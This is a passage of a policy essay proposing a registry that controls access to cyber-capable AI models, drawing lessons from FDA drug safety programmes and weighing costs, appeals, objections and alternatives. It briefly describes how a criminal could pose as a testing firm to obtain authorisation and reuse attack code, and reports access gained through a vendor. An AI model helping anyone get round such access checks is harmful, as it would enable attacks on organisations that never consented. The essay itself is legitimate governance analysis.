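5. The registry issues an authorisation number for those six testers, those addresses and those two weeks.
6. The developer checks the number at the start of each session and switches the capability on for that session only. If the model works on the developer's computers, the developer can block connections to any other address. If it works through the firm's computers, the developer can only compare the requests with the list.
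7. The number expires on the last day. The hospital receives a list of the sessions and can report any it did not expect.

Other applicants would need different checks.

| Applicant | What the registry verifies | What the authorisation covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | The firm, its testers and the client's permission | One client's listed systems | At the end of the job, after 30 days at most |
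| In-house security team | The organisation, the testers and its control of the systems, for instance by asking it to post a code on them | The organisation's own systems | After a year |
| Independent researcher | Identity, and published work or a reference from a software maintainer | Copies of software on the researcher's own machines | After six months |
| Victim of an attack in progress | A call back to the organisation | The victim's own systems | After 72 hours, while the registry completes its checks |

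The programme needs an emergency route because a hospital under cyberattack cannot wait for paperwork, just as clozapine patients could not. Without one, the programme would soon have to suspend its own rules, as the FDA did.

The biggest weakness in this design is that attack code can still work after the authorisation ends. A criminal could register a real company, set up a network running the same software as the intended victim, get permission to attack that network, and reuse the code elsewhere. The registry could require users to report any unknown flaw they find in widely used software to its maker within a few days. Security researchers already do this voluntarily, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A repair would shorten the time the code is useful, but many organisations install repairs slowly, so some attacks would still work.

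The developer would keep prompts and answers for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its strongest models. The registry would never see them, but would record who had access, when and for which client, and whom it refused. That record would be valuable to a thief because it would show which organisations had recently tested their defences and perhaps found them weak. The registry should therefore delete network addresses soon after each job.

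The registry could refuse an applicant only on published grounds, such as unproven identity, lack of the owner's permission or an earlier breach. The hospital could withdraw its permission at any time. A developer could stop a session immediately if it saw an attack on an unlisted system, but would have to tell the firm why within a day unless the police asked it to wait. The developer could also refuse whole classes of customer, such as the military, if it announced this in advance.

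Present programmes are weakest on appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, but may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Drug manufacturers have a better remedy, because they can take a dispute about the details of a programme to a Drug Safety Oversight Board that excludes the FDA staff who reviewed the drug. The board makes its recommendation within five days of meeting, and the FDA normally has to decide within seven more. But the law gives patients and pharmacists no such route, and in an AI programme the testers would need one most. A test often lasts only a week or two, so an appeals panel should rule within five working days. A firm could keep its access during a dispute over paperwork, but not during one over suspected misuse.

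Resellers would follow the rule for isotretinoin wholesalers, who may ship only to certified pharmacies. A cloud company would have to pass on the tester's identity and authorisation number or lose the right to sell the restricted capability. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, so contractors need the same checks as customers.

Anthropic argues that a security product built on the model poses much less risk if customers receive only a finished result, such as a suggested repair, and cannot instruct the model. The registry would approve such a product once, and its users would not have to register. OpenAI refers customers who want to build Daybreak into their products to a separate partner programme.

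*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders a lead over attackers, describes a stricter arrangement for capabilities too dangerous even for registered firms. The model's owner, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself, tests other organisations' defences and shares only the findings with them.

### How much work would it take?

In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. A compulsory programme for all developers would be larger. We assume 10,000 organisations with five users each, including 2,000 testing firms that each do 25 jobs a year. We also assume the times and the numbers of reviews and appeals.

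| Task | Number a year | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an organisation | 10,000 | 4 hours | 40,000 |
| Check a user's identity, mostly by software | 50,000 | 6 minutes | 5,000 |
| Confirm a client's permission | 50,000 | 30 minutes | 25,000 |
| Review a suspicious session | 12,000 | 1 hour | 12,000 |
| Hear an appeal | 500 | 8 hours | 4,000 |
| Total | | | 86,000 |

This work would take about 51 people, each working 1,700 hours a year, which is more than the EU had evaluating models when it began enforcing the AI Act. At $100 an hour, it would cost $8.6 million a year, or $860 per organisation, excluding software. The number of organisations is the least certain of these figures. If there were ten times as many, the registry would need about 500 people, still far fewer than the more than 60,000 bank examiners Carpenter and Ezell count in government agencies.

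Delay would probably cost more than staff. If each of the 50,000 jobs kept one $800-a-day tester idle for a day, the loss would be $40 million. Hiring more staff than the table implies would therefore be worthwhile if they could issue most numbers within an hour or two. Buddha and Rodriguez-Chavez, in *Evolving REMS for Complex Therapies*, suggest building drug programmes into electronic health records to cut separate paperwork. The registry could similarly work inside the software that firms already use to agree the terms of a test.

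### Lessons from the drug programmes

Clozapine patients suffered first from separate registries and then from the failure of a shared one. In an AI programme, developers could share the checks on people and permissions while each kept control of its own model. If the shared registry broke down, developers could keep accepting the numbers it had already issued.

Sharing checks also saves work. If every organisation in the estimate used two developers and each developer ran its own checks, the total would rise from 86,000 hours to 156,000. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large members including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already runs a system for sharing information about threats. But a group of large developers should not decide which firms may use a competitor's model. A shared system also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrongly refused firm loses access to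 every model at once. The registry should therefore share proven breaches, not suspicions.

Only the people who create the risk should carry the burden. For years, iPLEDGE required monthly counselling for patients who could not become pregnant. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of access to avoid this kind of mistake: anonymous use of deliberately limited models, registration for more capable ones, and vetting for the most powerful. This is sensible for separate models, but a teacher who uses the newest model to plan lessons should not need vetting. Since a developer can change the restrictions for each customer, it is better to attach the checks to dangerous requests. The developer would still have to decide carefully which requests count as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber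 defenders were meeting high refusal rates in August 2026.

Developers should also run the registry for several months before it can block anyone. During this trial, it would record whom it would have refused, and staff would check a sample. Such a trial could have shown before launch that the main rule for clozapine would cut off about half of patients from the drug. The law could bar developers from turning on blocking until fewer than, say, one in 50 legitimate requests would fail.

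Robottom and Sammarco advise drug companies to design a programme to prevent the harm if that is realistic, otherwise to detect it early, and failing that to limit the damage. Confirming permission helps prevent harm and reviewing sessions helps detect it early, so the registry would need a measure for each. The number of refusals would be a bad measure, for the same reason as the number of banned accounts. Auditors could instead pose as criminals with forged documents and invented clients, and publish the share who got through. They could also publish how long real misuse lasted before the developer stopped it, and how long honest applicants waited.

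Publishing the results would let outsiders judge them. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pushes To Publicly Release REMS Assessments* describes a similar FDA proposal for drugs, which would release companies' assessments along with the agency's own conclusions. A promise to study a product after release is not enough by itself. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

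The programme should end unless somebody makes a case for continuing it. Under drug law, by contrast, a programme stays in force if the FDA fails to act on a proposed change. Drug law requires assessments after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, which is far too slow for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A review every six months would be better. The regulator would remove a capability from the list once a model that anyone could download and afford to run did equally well on the same tests.

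Developers must not be able to use the programme against their rivals. Drug law bans this, but some brand-name manufacturers still withheld samples from generic competitors or prolonged talks on a shared system, according to testimony cited by the Congressional Research Service. AI developers have a similar incentive because they sell their own security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies' access programmes help determine which defenders can use the strongest tools. The registry should therefore apply the same criteria and deadlines to a developer's competitors as to other applicants, and keep their applications away from the developer's product teams. The drug-law ban had no remedy and failed, so a rejected competitor should be able to get a binding order for access.

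### Objections

Restricting a model's distribution can give defenders a useful head start even though, as critics point out, the head start is temporary. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and an interviewee in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* sensibly advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries already have capable models. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about eight months, which is long enough to repair a great deal of software. By contrast, Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE said that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders for them (Broadband Breakfast, *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure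 Exposed*).

Others fear the power that such a programme would create. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use safety measures as leverage over companies, and that countries worried about losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. The fear is reasonable, given that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An independent registry with published criteria would make arbitrary refusals harder, but it could not stop a government from also using export controls. The registry would also have to accept approvals from comparable registries abroad, or an American body would decide whether a hospital in Kenya could test its own network with the best tools.

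The Cato Institute objects that nobody outside the US government's current process knows what made certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for the government's early access is classified. This is a strong objection to secret criteria, but drug law shows that regulators can avoid secrecy. The FDA must publish each strict element within 30 days of imposing it and explain how it will reduce the risk. An AI regulator could publish the kind of test and the passing score while keeping the individual tasks secret, as examiners do.

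Some security professionals doubt the motive for the checks. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the know-your-customer rules for banks, and wonders whether it exists for safety or to protect the company from liability. It may well serve both purposes. A developer that cared only about liability would want a record of having asked, whether or not the answers were true, and the auditors' fake applications would expose its failure to check them.

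A programme is unlikely to catch every criminal. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Alternatives

Governments could also rely on something other than restricted distribution. The table compares the main options against three attackers.

| Measure | Thief with a stolen API key | Criminal posing as a testing firm | Attacker with a downloaded model |
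|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted distribution | Blocks the restricted capability | Blocks attacks on owners who did not agree, but the criminal may reuse code | No effect |
| Reporting duties alone | Warns others afterwards | Warns others afterwards | Little effect, because the developer sees nothing |
| Controls by business customers | Can prevent the theft or reveal the extra traffic | No effect | Protect only the systems of the customers that use them |
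| Removing the capability before release | Weakens the attacker, and defenders too | Weakens the attacker, and defenders too | Works only if every capable open model lacks it |
| Public defences | Leave fewer flaws to attack | Leave fewer flaws to attack | Leave fewer flaws to attack |

Reporting is the cheapest option and does not restrict access to useful tools. It suits common, limited harms because each report can help developers improve their filters before the next case. It is less suited to hacking, since a break-in can take only hours, and hardly suited at all to a possible epidemic. A restricted programme would still need reporting to identify its failures.

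Business customers can apply safeguards that a developer cannot. An article in TechRadar recommends that a company use fixed rules outside the model to decide what it may do, and require human sign-off, logging and a plan to undo each action. These controls would help a cryptocurrency exchange whose AI tool an attacker had hijacked. They would not stop a customer who intends harm, so they can supplement but not replace checks on who gets access.

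Removing a capability before release is the only one of these controls that a developer can build into open weights. For a hosted model, restricting access is usually better because defenders can still use the capability. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that denying a capability to all defenders could leave organisations increasingly exposed to adversaries who have similar tools. Removal is more attractive where few people have a legitimate use for the knowledge, as with some details of how to make a virus more dangerous.

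Cloud companies might narrow the gap left by downloaded models if they also checked their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such checks for anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading model. A government could extend them to customers who rent enough to run the largest open models, which do not fit on an ordinary computer. The threshold would have to be high, because thousands of honest companies rent servers to run smaller models. Cloud companies in other countries might not check at all.

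Public defences are the only measure in the table that works against every attacker, whichever model the attacker uses. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown, which is useful only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They propose first choosing which services to protect, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Governments, developers and security companies would then turn the models into tools that a water company or hospital can run, and send engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on software to find and repair security flaws in hospitals, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital for tests.

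This work is slow, and repairs can break things. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals and utilities also have trouble hiring people who can supervise the new tools. The eight-month lag therefore sets the timetable for both the programme and the public effort. If hospitals and utilities cannot install repairs in that time, the registry will have delayed the attacks without much reducing the damage, and the government might do more good by spending the money for the registry's 51 staff on engineers.
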